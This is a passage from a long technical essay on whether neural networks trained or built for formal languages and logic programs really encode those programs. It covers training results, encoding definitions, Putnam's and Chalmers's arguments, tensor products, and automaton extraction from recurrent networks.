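The network with hand-set weights has by far the lowest score on the description-length objective and is the only one that works on longer strings. From a random start, gradient descent ended at a description more than 3,000 times as long. The objective favored the correct network, but gradient descent failed to find it. Shaw and colleagues found the same problem in a tiny feedforward network that only had to copy its input. One likely cause is that the distribution used to encode the weights collapsed into a single broad peak. It should have several sharp peaks so that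 weights can share a few common values.

These results are compatible because training with a poor objective can move the weights away from a correct network they already encode, and training may never reach a correct network even with a good objective.

### Training on short strings and testing on long ones

Most experimenters train networks from random weights with ordinary methods, and tasks with known solutions can be used to test how often this works. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, tested simple recurrent networks (RNNs), LSTMs and transformers on 18 languages. Each network had five layers and about 64,000 weights, and had to accept or reject whole strings. It was trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on 5,010 strings of up to 500 symbols.

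Half of the strings belonged to the language. Random strings are often too easy to reject, so Butoi and colleagues made about half of the others by taking a string in the language and inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols. They plotted the transformer's errors against the number of edits for two languages, and the errors were highest for strings one or two edits away from a correct one.

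For each language they report two kinds of accuracy. One is the mean over ten runs. The other is the best result out of 40 runs that used longer strings to decide when to stop training. In this selection of their results, each cell gives the mean followed by the best:

| Language | RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Even Pairs (first and last symbols match) | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
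| Modular Arithmetic | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.88 |
| Cycle Navigation | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.93 |
| Marked Reversal (a string, #, the string backwards) | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.95 | 0.64 / 0.87 |

On parity, the best RNN is perfect, but the mean accuracy is only 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.24. This would fit four runs in ten solving the task and the other six guessing. The LSTM's mean of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.20, would fit eight successes in ten. So the same architecture, trained on the same strings, may learn parity or fail completely, depending on the starting weights and training settings.

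In the Cycle Navigation task, a string lists moves to the left or right around a circle of five positions and ends with a digit. The string is in the language if the digit matches the final position. A finite automaton with seven states recognises this language: five for the positions, one for acceptance and one for rejection. Recurrent networks can simulate any finite automaton, so a correct network exists, but no run of any architecture scored above 0.93.

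The errors were mostly strings with the right format and the wrong final digit. A network that checked only the format and ignored the moves would score about 0.9, by a rough count based on how Butoi and colleagues made the incorrect strings. The best networks may therefore have learned little or nothing about the circle. Larger networks, more near misses and more training data did not help. Butoi and colleagues list the best-run results under the heading "Expressivity", but a correct network is known to exist for this language, so the results measure how well training finds one.

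Marked Reversal is different because a correct network must store the whole first half of the string. A network with fixed finite memory cannot do this for strings of every length, so limited expressive power may explain part of the failure.

Butoi and colleagues also trained some networks to predict the next symbol, identify which symbols could come next, or both, in addition to accepting or rejecting strings. Identifying the possible next symbols was crucial for the RNN on Even Pairs, but predicting the next symbol made the LSTM worse on parity. Training only to accept or reject was most often the best of the four variants.

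### Telling rare tasks from hard ones

A network may do badly on part of a language because that part is difficult or because it rarely appears in the training data. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, separate these explanations by controlling how often that part appears.

The data come from probabilistic finite automata, which generate strings by moving at random from state to state. One automaton starts with a random choice between two branches. One branch produces a string of a's, and the other produces a mixture of a's and b's with an odd number of b's, which is a parity task. If the parity branch is rarely taken, the output contains few parity examples for a network to train on. But changing the probability of that branch also changes the lengths of the strings, so comparing automata directly would not separate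 the two effects.

The usual approach is to generate data from many automata, count how often each one visits a given state, and compare this count with the trained network's error there. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead fix the count in advance and generate random data that has exactly that count. To do this they need the probability of each possible count. Suppose that every step emits the symbol of interest with probability 0.3. Writing a step as 0.7 + 0.3c, two steps give

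(0.7 + 0.3c)² = 0.49 + 0.42c + 0.09c²

and the coefficient of cⁿ is the probability of n occurrences. Their algorithm carries out this kind of multiplication over the whole automaton, decides how many occurrences each string will have, and then generates the strings. Generating data at random until the count happened to be right would usually take far too long.

In the experiment with the parity branch, ten LSTMs and ten transformers were trained on each set of 500 strings, and the best of each was kept. The difference between the network's predictions and the automaton's true probabilities was measured separately for each state. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformer's error in the state for an odd number of b's levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. A shortage of examples therefore does not explain the difference.

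In another experiment, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used 952 random automata with 50 states each, and fixed the number of times a given symbol occurred for 97 of them. Under the usual approach, the error rose with the number of occurrences up to about 250, then fell. When they fixed the counts, the error fell from the beginning. The rise had come from the choice of automata, because those that rarely produce a given symbol tend to be easier to learn in other ways, and they supplied most of the data with low counts.

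In a third experiment, they kept the structure of one 40-state automaton fixed and varied only its probabilities. At three of the eight states they plotted, the two approaches' errors differed by roughly a factor of ten when there were few occurrences.

The same problem would affect experiments on logic programs, because some rules apply much more often than others. If a coin toss decides each truth value in the training interpretations, a rule with ten conditions applies in about one example in 1,000. If a network did poorly on that rule, the cause could be that the rule is hard to learn or that it rarely applies. To find out which, an experimenter would have to fix the number of examples in which the rule applies.

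Snæbjarnarson and colleagues do not present their work as a thorough comparison of architectures. They used one network size, about 128,000 weights, and did not tune the training settings. Their networks also received the automaton's exact probabilities at every step, which is more information than ordinary training data contain.

### Small networks and large language models

These experiments don't establish a limit on what today's large language models can do. The best transformer score on parity, 0.60, came from a network with 64,000 weights that was trained from scratch on 10,000 short strings and had to answer without intermediate steps. A large model has far more weights and training data, and it can write out a running count or a program to do the counting. Butoi and colleagues leave open why transformers do so much better on natural language than on formal languages.

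Abudy and colleagues also propose that the choice of penalty causes weaknesses in large models, such as errors with long numbers and in multi-step reasoning. The studies they cite for these weaknesses date from 2025 or earlier and describe models that developers have since replaced, so current models may not have the same weaknesses. Abudy and colleagues trained no large models, so their experiments do not test the proposed explanation.

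### A network trained on the even/odd program

Bader and colleagues trained their lookup-table networks with two-number codes on the even/odd logic program. Each hidden unit in these networks covers one region. The training examples were random interpretations paired with the correct result of applying T_P.

They designed a learning rule for this network. For each example, the responsible unit's outgoing weights move part of the way towards the correct output:

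new weights = η · (correct output) + (1 − η) · (old weights)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. Its incoming weights move towards the centre of the smallest square region that contains both the unit and the input. If a unit accumulates too much error, the algorithm adds another unit nearby, and it removes units that contribute little. A stricter rule for removing units gave a smaller network with more error. Bader and colleagues write that their method clearly outperformed a general-purpose method that also adds units during training, but they give no figures for the comparison.

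To test whether a trained network could find the program's supported model, the experimenters began with a single hidden unit and trained until the outputs were within a tolerance ε of the correct ones. They then connected the outputs back to the inputs and ran the network from five random starting points. From each, the state came within ε of the supported model's code in at most six steps and stayed there. T_P also needs six applications to settle the first six atoms.

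Once the one-step error is small, this convergence is largely a consequence of the mathematics. For this program, T_P is exactly u′ = v/4 + 1/4 and v′ = 1/3 − u in terms of the two codes. If the network's error at each step is at most ε, the errors in u and v satisfy

e_u′ ≤ e_v/4 + ε and e_v′ ≤ e_u + ε

so in the long run they cannot exceed 5ε/3 and 8ε/3. The five runs did slightly better than this bound. They were also five starting points for one trained network rather than five training runs, so they give no indication of how reliably the training succeeds.

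In another test, Bader and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 examples, removed a random third of its hidden units and continued training. The error rose only slightly and soon fell again, while the number of units returned to its earlier level. This shows that the network can relearn quickly, but not that the remaining units still held the lost information. Bader and colleagues say that when a unit fails, the results learned for its region are lost.

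The experiment shows that training can fill in the table for a simple program without anyone writing the entries by hand. However, it hardly tests generalisation. With three digits for each of the two numbers, there are 4³ = 64 regions. If the examples are spread evenly, about 300 are enough on average to reach every region at least once, so with 5,000 the network has probably seen all of them many times. The designers supplied the embedding, the regions and the numbering of the atoms.

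The two-unit linear network would have made the task much easier. Each new value is a weighted sum of u and v plus a constant, so there are only six unknown numbers. Three examples determine them:

| True atoms | Input (u, v) | Correct output (u′, v′) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (1/4, 1/3) |
| e(0) | (1/4, 0) | (1/4, 1/12) |
| o(0) | (0, 1/4) | (5/16, 1/3) |

Solving the resulting equations gives exactly the formulas above, which cover every atom. The lookup table needs at least one example for each of its 64 regions, and even then covers only six atoms. But choosing the linear network assumes that the program's rules are simple enough for it to represent. If a rule had two atoms in its body, three examples would still determine the six numbers, and the network would generally be wrong.

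## When a network can be said to mean a program

The network that Bader and colleagues trained settles within a small tolerance of the supported model's code. Whether it also has the meaning of the even/odd program depends on what it takes for a network to encode a program. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) gives a definition of encoding that covers logic programs and many other logics.

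### A definition of encoding

The definition starts with a decoding i, which assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network, since a state may leave some atoms undetermined. Two states that agree on the visible units must have the same decoding, even if their hidden units differ. One then runs the network from every starting state and collects the states that it settles in, keeps returning to or approaches in the limit. The interpretations of these limit states are combined by union if each state fixes all the relevant atoms, and by intersection if each fixes only some. If the result is not empty and contains only models of a set of statements L, the network is a *neural model* of L. If the result also determines everything that follows from L, the network is a *semantic encoding* of L.

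The network need not settle into a single state. In one of their examples, two threshold units switch each other on and off, and from any starting state the network ends up alternating between "both on" and "both off". If one unit represents atom A and the other atom B, the network encodes the statement that A and B have the same truth value.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez do not specify which decodings are allowed. Most systems give each atom its own unit, which limits them to finitely many atoms. A looser decoding uses some units to pick out an atom and others to give its truth value. For example, ten units could hold a number n in binary, and two more could hold the truth values of e(n) and o(n). Each state would describe two atoms, and the intersection over all 1,024 values of n would describe 2,048 atoms.

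For logic programs, they prove that a network N is a semantic encoding of P if it meets three conditions. Every supported model of P must be the decoding of some state. Both T_P and the network must always reach a fixed point. And for every state x,

i(N(x)) = T_P(i(x))

so that updating the network and then decoding gives the same result as decoding and then applying T_P.

To prove this, suppose a state x decodes to a supported model M. Since T_P leaves M unchanged, every later state also decodes to M, including the fixed point that the network reaches. Conversely, if x is a fixed point of the network, the equation implies that T_P leaves i(x) unchanged, so i(x) is a supported model.

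As written, this proof does not cover the even/odd program, because T_P approaches its fixed point without reaching it in finitely many steps. The argument still works if i and N are both continuous, since the decoding of the limit is then the limit of the decodings.

An approximating network does not satisfy the equation exactly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez class the 1999 network as an *approximate* encoding and would score it with a fidelity measure. This measure ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only for a neural model. They consider one easy to define here but do not define it. A natural choice is 1 − 2^(−n), where n is the lowest level at which the decoded final state differs from the supported model.

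The definition is more permissive than the theorem because it depends only on the state the network ends up in. A single unit that outputs 13/51 for every input is a semantic encoding of the even/odd program, since 13/51 is the code of the program's supported model, but the unit performs none of the program's inferences. If we want a network to carry out those inferences, we have to require that it satisfy the equation.

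### Three ways to get a different program

Even the equation leaves a good deal open. Take a network that computes the embedded T_P of the even/odd program exactly, and swap the names e and o in the decoding, so that the first digit of the code now gives the truth value of o(0) and the second that of e(0). No weight changes, and the network passes through the same states, but it now computes the operator of this program:

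```
o(0).
o(s(X)) if e(X).
e(X) if not o(X).
```

In its supported model, 0 is odd. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove a general result that covers such cases. If a one-to-one recoding of interpretations matches the models of two knowledge bases and preserves what follows from what, a network that encodes one knowledge base also encodes the other, provided the new decoding is admissible. Giving each atom its own unit does not rule out the swap, because each atom still has its own unit afterwards.

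We can also keep the names but read the digit 0 as true and 1 as false. The same network then computes the operator for the even/odd program's last two rules, without the fact e(0), and e is true of the odd numbers.

The network therefore fixes a function from numbers to numbers, but not which program's operator that function is. The choice of embedding settles that.

Even when the decoding is settled and the network makes no errors, different programs can have the same operator. For example, the operator of both {p if q} and {p if q; p if q and r} makes p true exactly when q was true. Antić (2024), in *Neural Logic Programs and Neural Nets*, calls such programs *subsumption equivalent*, a term from Maher. Hitzler and colleagues write that computing the operator T_P gives a network "a sort of semantics" to the extent that programs with the same operator may be treated as the same program.

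A program containing only the rule "p if q" can often be treated as equivalent to one that also contains "p if q and r", because the extra rule adds no conclusions. The difference matters to someone who edits the programs, since deleting "p if q" leaves the first program empty, while the second still derives p from q and r together. The 1994 construction preserves this difference by giving the first program's network one hidden unit and the second's two, so switching off the unit for "p if q" affects the two networks differently. But no list of inputs and outputs shows which rules a network contains, so computing the function perfectly does not establish that a network's internal states stand for the rules.

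Antić proves that every network of threshold units has the same operator as some program with weighted rules. He translates each unit into one rule, with the unit's incoming weights and threshold as the condition, so the program restates the network's wiring in another notation and does not recover any rules the network has learned.

The remaining case concerns approximation. Adding the fact e(21) to the even/odd program makes 21 even, and therefore not odd, in the new supported model. As a result, 22 is not even, so it is odd, and every later number also gets the opposite parity.

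The two operators, however, are almost identical. Applied to the same interpretation, they can differ only on e(21), which is at level 43, so their outputs in the base-4 code differ by at most 4⁻⁴³, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁶. Any network within ε of the old operator is therefore within ε + 1.3 × 10⁻²⁶ of the new one. By the fidelity measure suggested above, a perfect network for the old program would score 1 − 2⁻⁴³ on the new one, although it gives the wrong parity for all but 21 numbers.

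A stricter tolerance separates these two programs, but then the fact e(101), at level 203, causes the same problem. For every tolerance there are infinitely many such programs. Renumbering the atoms does not help either, because in any level mapping that makes the original program acyclic, e(21) must be above o(20), which must be above e(20), and so on down to e(0), so the level of e(21) is at least 43.

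Using separate numbers for the e atoms and the o atoms helps. The truth value of e(21) is then the 22nd digit of its number, and the difference grows to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which a 64-bit number can represent. The distance between two programs therefore depends on the embedding. A uniform tolerance treats high-level atoms as unimportant, though they may matter to someone who wants to know whether 22 is even. This problem arises even if we only require the network to compute the program's function.

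### Putnam's objection and Chalmers's reply

The swap of e and o used a simple decoding. The problem is much worse if any decoding is allowed. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

Putnam considers a system such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. Its states in the seven successive minutes can be labelled s₁ to s₇. To implement an automaton that alternates between states A and B, the rock must go through the sequence ABABABA. It does so because Putnam defines A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". If A stands for "p is true" and B for "p is false", the rock has spent seven minutes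 applying the operator of the program "p if not p".

Chalmers objects that an implementation must also support statements about what would happen in other circumstances, so the mapping must cover transitions that did not occur. For example, if a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state outside Putnam's list.

He then shows that this requirement is easy to meet. All it takes is a clock, which steps reliably through its states, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. Take the program from the 1994 construction:

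```
a.
c if a and not b.
c if not a and b.
```

It has eight interpretations, so use a dial with eight positions, one for each starting interpretation, and a timer that stops at 2. Decode each combination of dial and timer as the interpretation that T_P produces from that start after that many applications. Three of the eight rows look like this, with the true atoms in each cell:

| Dial set to | Timer at 0 | Timer at 1 | Timer at 2 |
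|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing true" | none | a | a, c |
| "only b true" | b | a, c | a, c |
| "everything true" | a, b, c | a | a, c |

The equation i(N(x)) = T_P(i(x)) holds for every state, including any the dial is never set to. A network that behaves like this timer therefore meets all the conditions of the encoding theorem, as long as this decoding is admissible. But the timer does no reasoning, and whoever wrote the table had to apply T_P to fill it in.

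*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also argues in general terms that someone free to define states as they like can reproduce the whole counterfactual structure. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defends a weaker claim against Chalmers, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of a single run. A single trace is not enough for a logic program, because T_P is defined for every interpretation.

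To fix this, Chalmers requires the parts to match as well as the whole. Each state of his *combinatorial state automaton* has several components. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a distinct region of the system and the transitions are right for every combination of component states. The timer fails this test because no part of it stands for b, but the 1994 network meets it. For example, if a is on and someone switches on the unit for b, c is off after the next pass, as the rules require.

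Taken literally, the test rules out networks with the base-4 embedding, because a single unit holds all the atoms. Chalmers admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, and mentions computers that move data around in memory. For him, the components must be independent in some strong sense. The digits of a base-4 code are arguably independent in this sense, since adding or subtracting 4⁻ᵏ changes only the atom at level k.

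Chalmers also admits that, under his definition, some systems count as implementations when they shouldn't. If every part of a system keeps a record of the previous states of all the parts, then under a suitable decoding the system implements any automaton of the right size. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No such system could exist in practice, but Chalmers thinks a better definition should exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition but doesn't work out what that means.

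Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the causal requirement more precisely. If an experimenter sets part of a network to some value, runs it, and translates the result into the terms of an algorithm, the result must match what the algorithm gives after the corresponding change. Such interventions distinguish the two networks for p, which no test of inputs and outputs can do.

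If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, the requirement still doesn't distinguish between algorithms for the same task. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, even if the translation has to be invertible and the interventions have to work. Their main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still lead to every output, and the network has enough units to match the algorithm's steps in order. They allow only interventions that use values actual inputs can produce.

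Sutter and colleagues' theorem proves that a translation exists, but they describe the one they construct as extreme overfitting. Nothing guarantees that anyone could learn it from limited data, or that a learned translation would work on new inputs. (They did fit such translations to untrained language models, which the next section covers with the other empirical tests.) Failure on new inputs is therefore a reason to reject a decoding, even one that fits every case observed so far.

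These arguments are all about whether a network's states stand for a program's symbols. Putnam's objection does not apply to the claim that a network computes a given function from numbers to numbers, and Putnam accepts that the choice of inputs and outputs is not arbitrary.

### Is a continuous decoding enough?

Odense and d'Avila Garcez mention continuity as a natural restriction, meaning that small changes in a network's state correspond to small changes in the interpretation. The approximation theorem of Hitzler and colleagues already assumes this, and also assumes that small changes in the interpretation correspond to small changes in the state.

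Requiring a decoding to be continuous excludes some decodings. Under a continuous decoding, states that are close enough together agree on all atoms up to a given level, so a small enough error in the network cannot change e(0). Without this property, approximating T_P would be pointless. Requiring the decoding to be one-to-one excludes more, because a one-to-one decoding preserves the number of fixed points and so cannot turn the even/odd network into a network for a program with two supported models.

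But these restrictions are too weak. For a system with finitely many separate states, like the timer and dial, every decoding is continuous. Even with infinitely many atoms, one can permute the truth-value combinations of any finite set of them and leave the other atoms unchanged. For example, the first four atoms have 16 combinations, which can be permuted in 16! (about 21 trillion) ways, and each permutation is continuous in both directions.

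A single example shows how much damage this can do. Read the first 42 digits of the base-4 code as usual, with 1 for true, and all later digits the other way round, with 1 for false. This decoding even preserves the level-based distance between interpretations. Under it, the unaltered even/odd network computes the operator of a program in which the rule for e(21) is

```
e(21) if not o(20).
```

and the other rules are as before. Since 20 is not odd, 21 is even, and every later number has the wrong parity. The fact e(21) produced the same supported model, but there the network was slightly inaccurate for the new program. Here it is exact.

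Odense and d'Avila Garcez's definition for one unit per atom requires the same rule to translate a unit's value into a truth value for every atom. Imposing the same condition on digits excludes this decoding. One can also prefer decodings with short descriptions, which counts against this one because having to mention the number 42 makes its description longer. However, Sutter and colleagues warn that there is no principled way to weigh a decoding's complexity against its accuracy.

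Both restrictions still allow a decoding that swaps e and o, or one that exchanges true and false everywhere. These decodings are as simple and uniform as the original, so one has to look beyond the network's structure to choose between them.

### Constituents that do causal work

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn asked for more than a good decoding. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they observe that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explain this by supposing that thoughts are built like sentences. The two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.

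In a network with one unit for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", the units share no parts. An observer may write similar labels next to them, but the labels have no effect on what the network does. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that such a network could have one ability without the other, so it does not explain why people have both. They accept that a network could implement a system of structured symbols, but then, they argue, the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would be only the hardware. General proofs that networks and symbolic systems can compute the same things therefore do not answer them. (According to Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, almost all such results are existence results anyway.)

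All three networks for the even/odd program can compute the same operator on the first few atoms, but only the two-unit linear network has a structure that makes it systematic. Its weights treat all numbers alike, so changing a weight changes the result for all of them. In the lookup table, one entry can be wrong while all the others are right. In the 1994 construction, the rules "e(3) if o(2)" and "e(4) if o(3)" have separate hidden units, so a network can lose one rule and keep the other.

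Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without giving each constituent its own units. In his *tensor product* method (1990), one vector represents an item, another represents its role, and multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other binds them. The sum of these products represents the whole structure.

For a small example, let the vector (0.6, 0.8) stand for e and (0.8, −0.6) for o, and give the numbers 0, 1 and 2 one column each. The interpretation in which e(0), o(1) and e(2) are true becomes a pattern over six units:

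| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper unit | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lower unit | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

No unit stands for o(1), but the dot product of the column for 1 with the vector for o is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so o(1) is true. The dot product of the same column with the vector for e is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so e(1) is false. Other units can compute these dot products with fixed weights, so the structure can influence what the network does next. The columns could also be mixed in the same way, so that every unit helped represent every atom.

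Like this method, the base-4 embedding multiplies each atom's truth value by its role and adds the results. The role of an atom at level k is the number 4⁻ᵏ. Because every role is a single number, no multiplication isolates one atom, and a network needs nonlinear units to read a digit.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the constituents of a tensor product are not really present. They argued that only the activities of the units exist, and only these can cause anything. Smolensky held that the units cause the network's behavior, while descriptions in terms of constituents explain it at a higher level, often only approximately. His position seems reasonable, since physicists also explain motion by splitting a force into components that nobody finds as separate objects.

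Their other objection is harder to answer. They argued that Smolensky needed to explain why minds *have* to be systematic, but had shown only that a network *can* be. Universal approximation theorems have the same limitation, since the lookup table satisfies them just as the linear network does.

This debate is also about whether internal states stand for symbols, but it adds the requirement that the states affect what the network does *because* of their structure. A network could meet that requirement even if its symbols referred to nothing.

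### Grounding the symbols

Harnad asked how symbols can have meaning of their own, rather than meaning that a reader supplies. In his proposed solution, sensory input first produces images that resemble it. The system then learns to detect the features in these images that distinguish one category from another. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, which the system can combine into new ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight after being told that it is a striped horse.

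The networks for the even/odd program have nothing of the kind. They receive codes of interpretations, and those codes come from a person.

One reply is that the program lacks grounding too. Its e could be interpreted as being about chess moves just as easily as the network's e could. The lack of grounding is therefore no reason to deny that the network has the same meaning as the program. Both get their meaning from the people who use them, as software normally does.

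A more ambitious reply is that symbols can get their content from what they do. Geiger and colleagues cite philosophers who hold that an internal state represents something because of its causal role in a working system, including its causes and effects. If only the role inside the program counts, swapping e and o doesn't change the meaning, because a program that derives o(0) from nothing and alternates from there uses the letter o for "even". But the chess reading gives e the same internal role as the arithmetical one, so the internal role does not determine what e is about. Causes outside the program have to count as well, which brings the reply close to Harnad's own view.

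A network connected to the world can still attach the wrong meaning to a concept and do well in training. Odense and d'Avila Garcez point to research on such cases, called *reasoning shortcuts*. Suppose a network is given pictures of positive numbers and has to label them e or o so that the last two rules of the even/odd program hold. It can label all the even numbers o and all the odd numbers e without breaking either rule. A picture of 0, together with the fact e(0), would expose the mistake.

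## What rule extraction and inspection find in trained networks

The observer has to find a network's decoding after training. Besold and colleagues list this as the last step of a cycle, in which one puts background knowledge into a network, trains it on examples, runs it, and extracts the result in symbolic form.

Most of the evidence comes from recurrent networks trained to accept or reject strings. If a finite automaton for the language is known, the observer can compare the extracted rules with it. The automaton's states then correspond to interpretations, and its transitions to applications of T_P.

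### Turning states into an automaton

The older extraction methods divide the network's possible states into regions and treat each region as one state of an automaton. The observer runs the network and records which region each input symbol leads to from each region. A standard procedure then merges automaton states that give the same results for every continuation of the string. Omlin and Giles (1996) cut every unit's range into equal intervals, while others find the regions with a clustering algorithm. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) applies the same idea to networks that select actions, using a table of the transitions seen in the data.

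A parity network with a single unit is enough to show how this works. It should accept strings with an odd number of 1s. Its state x starts at −0.5, and it accepts if x is positive at the end of the string. Reading a 0 replaces x with tanh(x − 0.1), and reading a 1 replaces it with tanh(−2x). After short strings the state is:

| String | State | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | −0.50 | no |
| 0 | −0.54 | no |
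| 1 | 0.76 | yes |
| 00 | −0.56 | no |
| 01 | 0.79 | yes |
| 10 | 0.58 | yes |
| 11 | −0.91 | no |

Dividing the range at 0 gives two regions. In every row, an input of 0 leaves the state in its region and an input of 1 moves it to the other. The extracted automaton therefore has two states, "even" and "odd", and correctly computes parity.

A bad division can instead produce an automaton that rejects every string. Suppose the boundary is at 0.8 and the observer follows one sample state from each region. From −0.5, a 0 leads to −0.54 and a 1 leads to 0.76. Both are in the lower region, so the search ends with a single, rejecting state.

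### Asking the network questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid fixing the regions in advance. They use the trained network as the teacher in L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton. L* requires a teacher that answers two kinds of question: whether a given string is in the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

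For the parity network, L* first queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network rejects the first two and accepts the third, so the string 1 must lead to a new state. L* then queries 10, which the network accepts, and 11, which the network rejects. L* uses these results to fill in the remaining transitions and proposes the two-state parity automaton after five queries.

The second kind of question is harder, because nobody can compare the automaton and the network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the proposed automaton with a second one, which they obtain by dividing the network's states into regions. At first there is only one region, so the empty string and the string 1 lead to the same state in the second automaton but to different states in the proposed one. The network also treats the two strings differently, so the division was too coarse, and the algorithm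 splits the region somewhere between −0.5 and 0.76. If the network's behavior had contradicted the proposed automaton, L* would have used the counterexample to refine it. After the split, the two automata agree and the extraction ends.

However, the network does not compute parity. Each 0 pulls the state down slightly, so after a 1 followed by seven 0s it has fallen from 0.76 to −0.07, and the network rejects a string it should accept. This is its only mistake on the 511 strings of up to eight symbols. Dividing the range into 20 equal intervals would have exposed the mistake, because the search would have followed the state down step by step. Weiss and colleagues make their first split fine to reduce the risk of missing such errors, which helps in networks with many units. They acknowledge, however, that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

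### What extraction has recovered

Weiss and colleagues trained networks on the seven Tomita languages, a standard test set of languages over 0 and 1 whose automata need at most five states. Their method extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. They also trained networks on 54 randomly generated automata and recovered the original language exactly in 36 cases. For automata with ten states and three input symbols, the extracted automata agreed with one group of gated recurrent networks, which had 50 to 500 units per layer, on at least 99.8% of random strings, even at a length of 1,000. An alternative extraction method, which divides each unit's range in two, often produced more than 60,000 states without completing an automaton in 1,000 seconds.

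*Fidelity* is the fraction of sampled strings on which the automaton and the network agree, so it depends on which strings are sampled. In the one-unit example, the two-state automaton agrees with the network on every string of up to seven symbols and on about 97% of random strings of 20 symbols. At 1,000 symbols, agreement is close to 50%, because each string contains on average about two runs of 0s that occur while the count is odd and are long enough to flip the answer.

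Rare strings can matter even more when one class dominates. For balanced brackets with letters in between, Weiss and colleagues compared their search for counterexamples with random sampling. Both methods had 400 seconds per network:

| Network | Search method | Agreement on training strings | Deepest nesting handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | comparing regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
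| LSTM | comparing regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

No finite automaton handles brackets nested to every depth, so even 99.98% describes an approximation that fails beyond some depth.

Fidelity also does not measure whether the network learned the intended task. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, extraction revealed that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. An automaton that reproduces this mistake has higher fidelity than one that corrects it. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) concludes that any comparison of extraction methods is biased by how the networks were trained, because a poor result may be due to either the extraction or the training.

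High-fidelity extraction with L* is good evidence about the function a network computes, but much weaker evidence that the network's states stand for the automaton's states. L* builds its automaton from accept-or-reject answers and uses the network's states only to help search for counterexamples. Two networks that accept the same strings could therefore yield the same automaton, even if they work differently inside.

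### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that an extracted automaton may be an illusion. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Nearby states of a network may not meet this condition. Kolen ran a network with three state units from a thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, some gave a different output from the rest, and after fifty, they had spread over the full range of states the network visits. In such a network, however small the regions used for extraction, some will contain points with different futures, and the extracted automaton will seem to choose its next state at random.

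The program "p(X) if p(s(X))" behaves this way because its operator drops a digit of the code at every step. A region that fixes only the first n atoms does not determine whether p(0) is true after n steps, so no finite division into such regions gives definite transitions.

The problem does not arise for acyclic programs with injective level mappings. In these programs, the truth values of the first n atoms in one interpretation determine their truth values in the next, so grouping the codes by their first n digits gives a proper finite automaton for every n. A sufficiently accurate network has the same property.

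Kolen also argues that the complexity of the language attributed to a system comes from the observer. In Kolen's example, an observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record consists of runs such as rrrrlllll, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. Collecting such runs from wheels of all speeds gives a language like aⁿbⁿ, which requires a counter. If the observer adds a third region between the other two, the language becomes like aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which belongs to a more complex class, even though the wheels are the same.

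The example is weaker than it looks because its infinite languages come from pooling wheels of infinitely many speeds. With two regions, a single wheel produces at most three different runs. The basic point still holds, since the boundaries at 0 and 0.8 gave different automata for the same parity network.

### Replies to the objection

An observer can derive the regions from the network's own behavior instead of choosing them freely. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, start with two regions, the states where the network accepts and the states where it rejects. They split a region only if some symbol takes two of its states to different regions, and repeat this until no more splits are needed. If the process ends, the resulting automaton matches the network exactly.

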